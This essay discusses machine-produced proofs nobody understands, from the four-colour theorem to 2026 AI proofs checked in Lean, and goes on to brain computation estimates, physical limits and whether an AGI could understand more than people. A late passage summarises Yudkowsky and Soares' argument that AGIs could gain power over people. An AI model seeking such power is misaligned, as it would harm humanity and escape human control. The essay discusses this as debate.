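In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They began by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering one with the fewest countries. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that if a map containing one of these arrangements needs five colours, so does some smaller map. But they had started with the smallest such map, so no map needs five colours. The outline is easy to follow, but checking the arrangements took about 1,200 hours of computer time.

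The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician had read through the whole proof of the four-color theorem and checked each step. He argued that mathematicians who accepted it were relying on evidence that a machine had worked properly, which made the theorem more like a result in physics. He compared them to Martians who trust a brilliant mathematician named Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof.

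Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied that people survey a proof to find out that it is correct, but surveying it isn't what makes it a proof. This seems right, and proof checkers have since weakened Tymoczko's objection further. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) mentions a 2008 version of the four-colour proof that software can check step by step from the axioms. The core of such a checker can be short enough for a person to read, so someone can understand why its results are reliable without reading the proof.

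But a reliable verdict shows only that the theorem is true. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy over the four-colour theorem reflected mathematicians' desire to understand why it was true, and had little to do with doubts about its truth. Boston Review calls his article the classic statement of the view that mathematicians seek understanding.

A more recent proof is too long for anyone to read. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. There are about $3.6 \times 10^{2355}$ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, so they couldn't try them all. Their program split the problem into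 about a million cases and ruled out each one, which took 800 processors about two days. The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, and reading it at 10 bits per second would take about five million years.

Like the digits of pi, this proof has a short description, because the program that produced it is far smaller than its output. But mathematicians don't have a short explanation of why the result is true. Perhaps there is no reason why the limit is 7,825 rather than 7,900, in which case people who know the result and the method aren't missing anything. But there might well be a reason why two colours eventually fail, and nobody can get it from 200 terabytes of ruled-out cases.

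### The machine-written mathematics of 2026

In 2026, AI systems began producing proofs faster than mathematicians could read them. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups of results. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They considered it normal for research mathematics that OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

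A proof that passes the check could still be wrong if the checker has a bug. This is unlikely, because the part of Lean that checks proofs is small. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have also written versions of it in several languages. The same bug probably wouldn't appear in all of them. A mistake in translating the mathematical statement into code is more likely. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but someone has to confirm that it is the statement mathematicians cared about. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for OpenAI's results.

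A correct proof may not match the explanation that comes with it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and released a paper and a computer-checkable proof written in Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. If he is right, mathematicians can know that the result holds, but the paper may explain a different proof from the one that was checked.

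Some of the October papers were also very hard to read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age that a senior colleague had tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, spared the number theorist Dongryul Kim some technical difficulties in his own work, according to *FT* (2026), 72news.ru's Russian summary of a Financial Times report. But other mathematicians hadn't finished checking the proof, and Kim didn't know whether anyone understood it. He can use the result as a chunk, as a driver uses the speed on a dial, even if nobody yet understands the reasoning behind it.

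On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional proof, which he said would be far too long for anyone to check. By the next day, independent mathematicians had verified the code with several checkers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

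Most mathematicians already thought the hypothesis was true. By Shannon's measure, someone who was 95% sure gains only about 0.07 bits from learning that it is true. Mathematicians had hoped for new mathematics that would explain why it is true, and they still have to look for it in the code.

The length of the code may not be the main obstacle. If a line averages 40 characters at one bit each, 17 million lines carry about 680 million bits. That is less than Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers, and reading it at 10 bits per second would take a little over two years without sleep. These assumptions are rough, but the code is clearly far smaller than the 200-terabyte proof. A person could still read every line of the code without understanding what it proves, unless they found chunks that reduced thousands of lines to a single idea.

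A theorem with a long machine proof may also have a shorter explanation. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI, and mathematicians were still working through it in November. At 3,000 characters a page, the draft contains about 2.7 million bits, roughly 1/250 as many as the code. If it is correct, people will have an account of the theorem written by one person.

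At a Stanford symposium in spring 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao used the term "proof digestion" for simplifying a proof, explaining it and connecting it to other mathematics. He proposed judging its success by whether someone can give a talk about the proof and take questions, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said at the same meeting that people might soon be able to outsource thinking, but not understanding.

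Bubeck's remark is a problem for the idea that a computer is just a faster pencil. A good enough program might turn 17 million lines into a readable book, but somebody still has to read it. Many mathematicians want the AI companies to help with this. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by the mathematicians' advisory group AGMAI, has a category for papers "not yet understood by anybody" and recommends that companies releasing them help pay for the work of understanding them. OpenAI has said it will fund workshops and conferences for this purpose, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

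Human experts have managed to digest an AI's proof at least once. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's model proved a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had unpacked the proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. The experts had some advantages. kwnorton, in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, notes that people had edited one version for readability. The proof also built on techniques that Alexander Dunn, one of the mathematicians checking it, had helped develop, so he presumably had many of the necessary chunks already.

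The same may be true of the Riemann proof. According to 72news.ru, the mathematician Ana Caraiani called it largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people created. A few weeks of confusion is very weak evidence against Deutsch's view, though centuries of failure to follow the proof would count heavily against it. Mathematicians spent decades on the four-colour theorem without finding a proof they could check by hand, so an explanation of the Riemann proof may also take a long time.

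### Whether a group can understand

Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in October 2026 to discuss research in the age of AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that a paper's authors "collectively understand" it in detail unless they have clearly divided up the roles. It adds that machine checking doesn't replace this responsibility. The recommendation assumes that a group can understand something.

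The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a group may know something that none of its members knows. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in it. If knowing a result requires having the evidence for it, no single author knew the result. But it would be strange to conclude that nobody knew it. Either each author knew it by trusting the others, without having all the evidence, or only the group knew it.

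Trusting someone is often enough to know a fact. Most people, for example, know how far away the Sun is only because they trust astronomers. But someone who takes a colleague's number on trust can't explain why it is right. Trust therefore doesn't give each author an understanding of the whole experiment, and if anyone understands all of it, it is the group.

Boudry and colleagues think groups do understand such things. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle found using an enormous accelerator, but they argue that the scientific community does. They complain that mysterians consider only one isolated brain. A group can certainly do what a person who understands something can do, as long as each question reaches a member who can answer it. For example, ten authors on a stage could together give Tao's talk and take questions.

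The Chinese room is a problem for group understanding too. A thousand clerks could divide up the rulebook and answer questions in Chinese without any of them understanding any of the conversation. Physicists on a large experiment differ because each understands one part and knows roughly how it fits with the others. That overlap seems to make it reasonable to say that the group understands the experiment, but each member's share must still be small enough for one person to understand. If an explanation has many parts that somebody must relate all at once, adding people won't help much, because they would have to pass the parts to one another in speech or writing.

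The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large part of the mathematics of symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the original proof, which fills more than 10,000 pages across hundreds of papers. Counted the same way as Masullo's draft, 10,000 pages contain about 30 million bits, or 3% of Landauer's estimate. One person's memory could probably hold the proof, but finding it took far more work than one person could do in a lifetime.

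In the early 1980s, leading members of the project to classify the finite simple groups announced that the proof was complete. But one long case was unfinished, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did not publish the missing part, which ran to more than 1,000 pages, until 2004. The mistake was easier to make because so few people could follow the whole proof.

Some of the mathematicians have since spent decades writing a shorter, better organised version, partly because few younger people have learned the original. If everyone who understands the proof died before the new version was finished, the pages would still be in libraries, but no person or group would understand them until someone worked through them again.

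## FLOPS, the limits of physics, and artificial general intelligence

Machines wrote some of the proofs that nobody yet understands, so an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might also understand things that people never will. Comparisons between such a machine and a brain often start with FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations a computer does per second. A person's throughput of 10 bits per second can't be used to estimate the brain's equivalent in FLOPS, because it leaves out the computation inside the brain.

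### Estimating the brain's FLOPS

Joe Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOPS would be enough for a computer to do any mental task that a brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He sought a sufficient number, which may be well above the minimum. In his analogy, if an old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then that many are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need far fewer.

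He most trusts the method of counting the signals that pass between brain cells. A neuron sends electrical pulses called spikes, which reach other neurons through synapses and affect whether they fire. Processes inside a cell affect the rest of the brain only if they change the signals the cell sends. A model that reproduces those signals accurately can therefore leave out most of the chemistry.

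The calculation needs three numbers. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses. Carlsmith thinks a typical neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. A simple model needs about one operation to work out what a spike does when it arrives at a synapse, and he allows up to 100 in case real synapses are more complicated. Multiplying the lowest values together, and then the highest, gives

$$10^{14} \times 0.1 \times 1 = 10^{13} \quad\text{and}\quad 10^{15} \times 1 \times 100 = 10^{17} \text{ FLOPS.}$$

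AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* estimates that the brain has 1.8 to $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ synapses. At one spike per second and ten operations per spike, that gives an intermediate value of about 2 to $3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPS.

The range also allows 100 to a million operations a second for computing whether each of the brain's $10^{11}$ neurons fires. Carlsmith expects many neuroscientists to consider the top of that range unnecessarily detailed. But one team needed such a large artificial network to imitate a single neuron that imitating the whole brain by their method might take $10^{21}$ FLOPS. However, neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so modeling every one may be unnecessary. Carlsmith found the reasons for a lower number more convincing, though he warns that the experts he met may have leaned that way.

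His second method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do. Image-recognition software needs about $10^9$ operations to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, which gives $10^{10}$ FLOPS. Carlsmith multiplies this by 100 because people still see better than the software he used. Assuming the task uses between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain, he gets $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ FLOPS for the whole brain. He calls some of these inputs "very made-up". Similar estimates based on the retina run from $10^{12}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOPS, too wide a range to be very useful.

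A third method compares how fast brains and computers move information internally. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith's employer, thought that by this measure the brain was no better than a \$10,000 computer chip of the time, which suggests $10^{14}$ FLOPS or less. AI Impacts made a similar comparison with supercomputers and got $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$. Carlsmith hadn't checked either figure. The remaining method uses the brain's energy supply and a law of physics to set an upper limit.

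In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, he concludes that $10^{15}$ FLOPS is more likely than not to be enough. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than $10^{21}$ FLOPS at less than 10%.

Merkle had reached a similar number from the brain's energy use. A signal in an insulated nerve fibre jumps between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart, and each jump uses about $5 \times 10^{-15}$ joules. If the brain has 10 watts available for signals, it can therefore power at most $2 \times 10^{15}$ jumps a second. A jump isn't an arithmetic operation, so the close agreement is probably luck, but it would be surprising if the brain did vastly more useful operations a second than the number of jumps it can power.

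The RTX 4090, the graphics card that does $8.3 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPS, is above the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Twelve of them reach $10^{15}$, and about 1,200 reach the top of the range. But a computer also needs enough memory to hold its data and a way to fetch it quickly. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a brain, storing the strength of every synapse would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the wiring at every step.

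### What physics allows

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer (not the Thomas Landauer who measured human memory) argued that erasing a bit costs a minimum amount of energy. To erase a bit is to put a switch into a fixed position, whichever position it was in before. Two possible states become one, and the lost difference has to show up somewhere else, as heat in the surroundings. The minimum is $kT \ln 2$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is a constant of nature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, it comes to $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

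$$\frac{20}{1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 310 \times \ln 2} \approx 7 \times 10^{21} \text{ bits per second.}$$

This is about seven million times Carlsmith's central estimate. The real gap is smaller, because a computer erases many bits in each arithmetic operation. Carlsmith puts the limit for 20 watts with present circuit designs at about $10^{19}$ FLOPS, which is still 10,000 times his estimate for the brain.

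Landauer's argument also does not put a strict limit on computing, because it applies only to erasing information. In theory, a computer that kept enough of its intermediate results to run backwards could do almost any calculation while erasing very little.

The same law applies to machines, and current machines are further from the limit than brains. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, or about $5 \times 10^{-12}$ joules per operation. A brain doing $10^{15}$ operations a second on 20 watts would use about 270 times less energy per operation.

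There is also a limit on storage, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein found in the early 1980s while thinking about black holes. Freiberger (2014), in *The limits of information*, goes through his reasoning. Describing a cup of tea down to the last molecule takes a certain number of bits, which is a measure of the tea's entropy. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. But if someone drops the tea into a black hole, its entropy disappears from the outside world. To save the law, Bekenstein proposed that a black hole has entropy too, in proportion to the area of its surface. Physicists can calculate the least by which that area grows when a package of mass $m$ and radius $r$ goes in. The package can't have contained more entropy than the black hole gains, so the number of bits $I$ in it must satisfy

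$$I \le \frac{2\pi c\, m r}{\hbar \ln 2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant.

*Bekenstein bound*, an archived encyclopedia article, gives an upper limit of $2.6 \times 10^{42}$ bits for a 1.5-kilogram brain, treated as a ball with a radius of 6.7 centimetres. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* puts the capacity of the synapses at about $10^{15}$ bits, which is more than $10^{27}$ times smaller. *Genesis*, a physics paper that works out the bound for a whole person, mentions later work suggesting that the formula's result is too high by a factor of at least 100, but this hardly matters when the gap is so large.

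As *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* points out, the limit doesn't depend on how or where an object stores its information. A computer with the size and mass of a brain therefore has the same limit as a brain, but engineers can build a bigger computer with a higher limit.

Even the best possible computer might fall well short of Bekenstein's figure. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) repeats the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that one kilogram of matter in a one-litre container can store at most about $10^{31}$ bits and do at most about $10^{51}$ operations a second. To reach these limits, the machine would have to turn its entire mass into energy, so it would resemble an explosion.

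Neurons are much closer to a limit of their own. They make spikes by opening protein valves called ion channels, and heat can open a channel by accident. A thick axon (the fibre that carries spikes away from a neuron) has so many channels that one accidental opening makes no difference, but in a thin axon it can set off a false spike. *Axon size matters* describes a model, based on rat and squid axons, in which the rate of false spikes rises exponentially as the axon gets thinner.

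The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, who worked on that model, told *Scientific American* in *The Physical Limits to Genius* that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a width of 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six false spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. The exact cut-off is uncertain. *Modelling the Effects of Electrical Coupling between Unmyelinated Axons of Brainstem Neurons* puts it at 100 nanometres, while *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* found that axons are fully reliable only above 500. Very small neurons would also lack room for the mitochondria needed to fuel their extra spikes, according to *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*.

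If neurons can't shrink much, a better brain might have to be bigger, so signals would have further to travel. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises the speed by only about 40%. The human brain already uses 20% of a resting body's energy, though it makes up only 2% of the body's weight. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit to what brains can do, but expects each further improvement to require more resources and bring less benefit.

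Transistors have a similar problem with noise. When Scientific American's article appeared, the smallest features on chips were 14 nanometres across, and below 10 nanometres a single stray atom could make a transistor unreliable. But engineers can switch to a different design, which isn't possible in evolution because it only modifies existing ones.

### Twelve graphics cards are not a mind

If $10^{15}$ FLOPS is enough to match a brain, anyone with twelve good graphics cards has enough computing power for an AGI, but they would also need the right program. At present, engineers mostly get such programs by training, which takes far more computing than running the result. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about $10^{10}$ operations to label one picture and took about $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as many.

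It is fairer to compare a training run with a person's first thirty years, which cover everything from learning to talk to getting a doctorate. Thirty years is about $9.5 \times 10^8$ seconds, so a brain running at $10^{15}$ FLOPS does about $10^{24}$ operations in that time.

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. PaLM, which Google announced in 2022, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. That comes to $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or two and a half times the thirty-year total. Few people thought PaLM could do the full range of human work. Meta reported $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. Companies seldom publish the number for their newest models, but the research group Epoch AI estimated about $5 \times 10^{26}$ for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, which is 500 times the thirty-year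 total.

So general intelligence depends at least as much on what a system's operations do as on how many it performs. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time takes almost a million additions, but the numbers form half a million pairs that each add up to 1,000,001, so one multiplication gives the same total. If the brain's learning method is better than the one engineers use, the brain could learn much more with the same number of operations.

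People seem to need far less material to learn from than AI systems do. A person who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would get through about 1.3 billion words in thirty years. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 10,000 times as much. Carlsmith mentions that AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from about 5 million games against itself. A professional who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000.

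The factor of 500 is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on Carlsmith's central estimate. At $10^{17}$ FLOPS, thirty years of brain activity comes to $10^{26}$ operations, and Grok 4 used only five times as many. The thirty-year total also leaves out the computation done by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whose results a baby inherits in its genes. The models have also learned different things than a person does. No thirty-year-old has read in a hundred languages or can write software in most of the common programming languages, and by 2026 some models could prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

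The comparison doesn't show that AGI requires a computer as fast as a brain, either, since a better method might work on a slower one. Deutsch goes further and thinks the computer he already owns could probably run an AGI.

### How much a faster machine gains

A faster machine finishes sooner, and for many tasks it can also solve bigger problems. How much bigger depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. Suppose a task involves $n$ items. If it takes $n$ steps, a machine a million times faster can handle a million times as many items in the same time. If it takes $n^2$ steps, as comparing every item with every other does, the same machine can handle a thousand times as many.

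But some tasks take $2^n$ steps. For example, the number of steps needed to try every setting of a row of $n$ switches doubles with each extra switch. Because $2^{20}$ is just over a million, a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more switches in the same time. The table shows how many switches different machines could handle if each setting took one operation. The last row uses the estimate in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe has done at most about $10^{120}$ operations so far.

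| Machine | Operations | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| A person with pencil and paper (0.1 FLOPS), for a year | $3 \times 10^{6}$ | 21 |
| A brain at $10^{15}$ FLOPS, for a year | $3 \times 10^{22}$ | 74 |
| 20 watts at Rolf Landauer's limit, for a year | $2 \times 10^{29}$ | 97 |
| One kilogram at Lloyd's limit, for a year | $3 \times 10^{58}$ | 194 |
| The whole universe since the Big Bang | $10^{120}$ | 398 |

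If a lock has 400 switches and only one setting opens it, no mind could count on opening it by trial and error.

People can still solve some problems that look like this without trying every possibility. The program that settled the Pythagorean triples problem faced far more colourings than a computer using the whole universe could check, but it could rule out enormous numbers of them at once. Nobody has found a method for the travelling salesman problem that is always both exact and fast, or proved that none exists. If an AGI found such a method, the method would be more useful than any increase in speed.

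Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think machines could be far faster thinkers than people. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If doing the work of one spike took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. They offer this as an illustration of what physics permits and note that nobody knows how many transistors it takes to simulate the process that determines whether a neuron fires.

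A machine that fast would do a century of thinking in under four days. It could handle only about 13 more switches in the switch problem, but the limits set by the length of a human life would barely constrain it. The 317 years that a person might need to read everything in someone else's brain would shrink to 12 days. The machine might also be able to read a full account of someone's decision, even if the account is too long for any person to read.

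Speed can't make up for a missing idea, though. If the device with two switches and a lamp ran a million times faster, it would give the same wrong answer sooner. Speed helps a mind understand more when an explanation is long, or when the mind already has a method that will eventually find the explanation.

### Which human limits a machine would share

Most of the limits psychologists have measured apply to people, not to minds in general. A home WiFi network carries about ten million times as many bits per second as a person does. People memorise at about 2 bits per second, while a computer can copy everything another computer has learned. When the last experts on a long proof die, their understanding is lost, but an AGI could leave behind as many copies of itself as there was hardware to run. There is also no reason to expect a machine to be limited to relating four variables in one step.

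Size is also less of a problem for machines. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second, so a signal takes at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time, light travels 450 kilometres. Signals could cross a computer the size of a large building much faster than they cross a brain, and the computer could have its own power station.

Some of the brain's limits might also apply to an AGI, in a different form. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram compares brains with language models. A brain turns the signals from millions of sense cells into one decision at a time, and a language model turns a long text into one token at a time. He thinks animals have a single train of thought because a body can't go two ways at once. If so, an AGI controlling one robot might also need a single train of thought,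 while one controlling a thousand robots might not.

An AGI might also inherit limits from the people who build it. McGinn's argument about consciousness concerns how human minds form concepts, and a machine could presumably form them differently. But a machine that learned mainly from human writing might start with mostly human concepts. Wolfram notes, however, that neural networks contain millions of patterns that behave rather like concepts, most of which match no human word. He isn't sure whether these are useful ideas or by-products that mean nothing outside one part of one network.

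The mathematical limits apply to every finite machine. An AGI couldn't solve the halting problem either, and a memory a thousand times larger would raise the limits that Legg and Chaitin found but not remove them. Anyone who argues that people can't understand everything because their brains are finite has to say the same about an AGI. That argument doesn't settle whether the AGI could understand something that people couldn't.

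Chaitin's limit depends on the length of the axioms, so a larger machine could have an advantage. An AGI with a trillion bits of axioms might prove that a particular string needs more than a billion bits to describe (a billion bits is about what a person remembers in a lifetime). People would have to take the axioms on trust, since nobody could learn them all.

### What an AGI might understand and people could not

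Deutsch expects no such difference in principle. In his view, people are already universal explainers, and an AGI would be another one, perhaps faster and with more memory. Wolfram partly agrees. He thinks that beyond a low threshold, almost all systems can do computations as sophisticated as any other system's, so no mind ranks above all others in that respect. But he also thinks a bigger brain could grasp more than a human one.

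His reason depends on an idea he calls computational irreducibility. For some systems, the only general way to find out what they will do is to follow their rules one step at a time. Two simple patterns show the difference. Both start with a row of white squares with one black square in the middle, and a rule determines each new row from the one above it. Under the first rule, a square is black if exactly one of the squares to its upper left and upper right is black. A short argument shows, without drawing all the rows, that after 1,024 steps there are exactly two black squares, each 1,024 places from the middle.

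The second rule is hardly more complicated. If the square to the upper left is white, the new square is black when at least one of the other two squares above it is black. If the square to the upper left is black, the new square is black only when both of the others are white. This produces a pattern so irregular that nobody has found a shortcut for predicting the middle column. (Nobody has proved that there isn't one, either.)

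If there is no shortcut, an AGI has to work through every step, just as a person does. It can work out more of the pattern than a person can, but it doesn't understand the pattern any better, because both can state the rule, apply it and explain why each square has the colour it has. Irreducibility therefore limits prediction for every mind without giving larger minds an advantage in understanding.

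Wolfram thinks the advantage of a bigger brain would instead come from what he calls pockets of reducibility. These are regularities, present even in an irreducible system, that let a mind predict an outcome without working through every step. Science consists of finding them. There are infinitely many, so no finite brain could find them all, but a bigger one could hold more of them in mind at once and build further ideas on them. He compares a person listening to such a mind with a dog that hears a conversation about philosophy and recognizes an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

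Wolfram's examples are less persuasive than the general idea. He points out that people couldn't fly quadcopters, small aircraft with four rotors, until computers took over most of the control. But how a quadcopter flies is fairly simple to explain, and pilots just couldn't control four things at once quickly enough. He also suspects that nothing like a brain will ever understand combinators, a notation that builds all of mathematics, including numbers and addition, out of a few symbols that rearrange other symbols. Most people find combinators almost impossible to read. Yet logicians have proved a great deal about them, so the difficulty seems to be with reading them at sight. And if Wolfram is right that bigger brains wouldn't understand them either, they can't be an example of something an AGI would understand and people wouldn't, at least if the AGI works like a brain.

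A better example is Wolfram's suggestion that a bigger brain could make "grand analogies" between distant subjects. Someone has to know both subjects well to notice that an idea from one solves a problem in the other, and nobody lives long enough to learn every pair. An AGI might know them all. But a connection that is hard to find can be easy to explain, and once the AGI had found one, people might need to learn only the parts of each subject that it used. Wolfram says that most advanced abstractions don't feel different in kind once he has understood them, and that several ideas in his programming language seemed to need a bigger brain but turned out to need only teaching. He suspects that some others do need more capacity, but he doesn't identify one that has resisted every attempt to teach it.

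Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AGIs could be much faster than people, could copy themselves and share what they learned, and could think better thoughts. A lead in only one or two of these might be enough to give AGIs power over people. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with the Spanish conquistadors, who overcame other societies although everyone had the same kind of brain. They don't claim that there are things people could never understand, but if they are right, the practical gap between people and machines could be enormous even if Deutsch is right about what people could understand in principle.

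Deutsch answers that people could use the same technology to speed themselves up. But that would take time, and a machine 10,000 times faster would do 10,000 years of thinking in each year that people spent catching up. The machine might also keep improving, in which case people could remain permanently behind, able to understand any of its ideas given enough time but never reaching the latest one. This counts as a limit on understanding only if "could never understand" includes ideas that people are able to understand but won't have time to.

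A limit of the stronger kind would require the machine to have an explanation that no series of small steps could convey to a person. Problems with no pattern don't qualify, because a machine can only guess at those too. The best candidate is probably a pattern that depends on many variables at once. Suppose an AGI could consider a million times as many combinations in one step as a person can. If a person can relate four two-valued variables, which have 16 combinations, the machine could relate 24, which have about 17 million.

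With that ability, the machine might see at a glance why a market crashed or a patient fell ill when 24 conditions came together. It could still try to teach people what it saw by grouping the conditions into chunks. If that worked, a person could learn the explanation in stages and perhaps come to find it obvious. If no grouping worked, the person could check that the machine was right about any of the 17 million combinations, but might never see why they fitted together. Nobody knows whether any real subject is like this, and until a machine finds one and fails to teach it, Deutsch can reasonably say that nobody has given an example.
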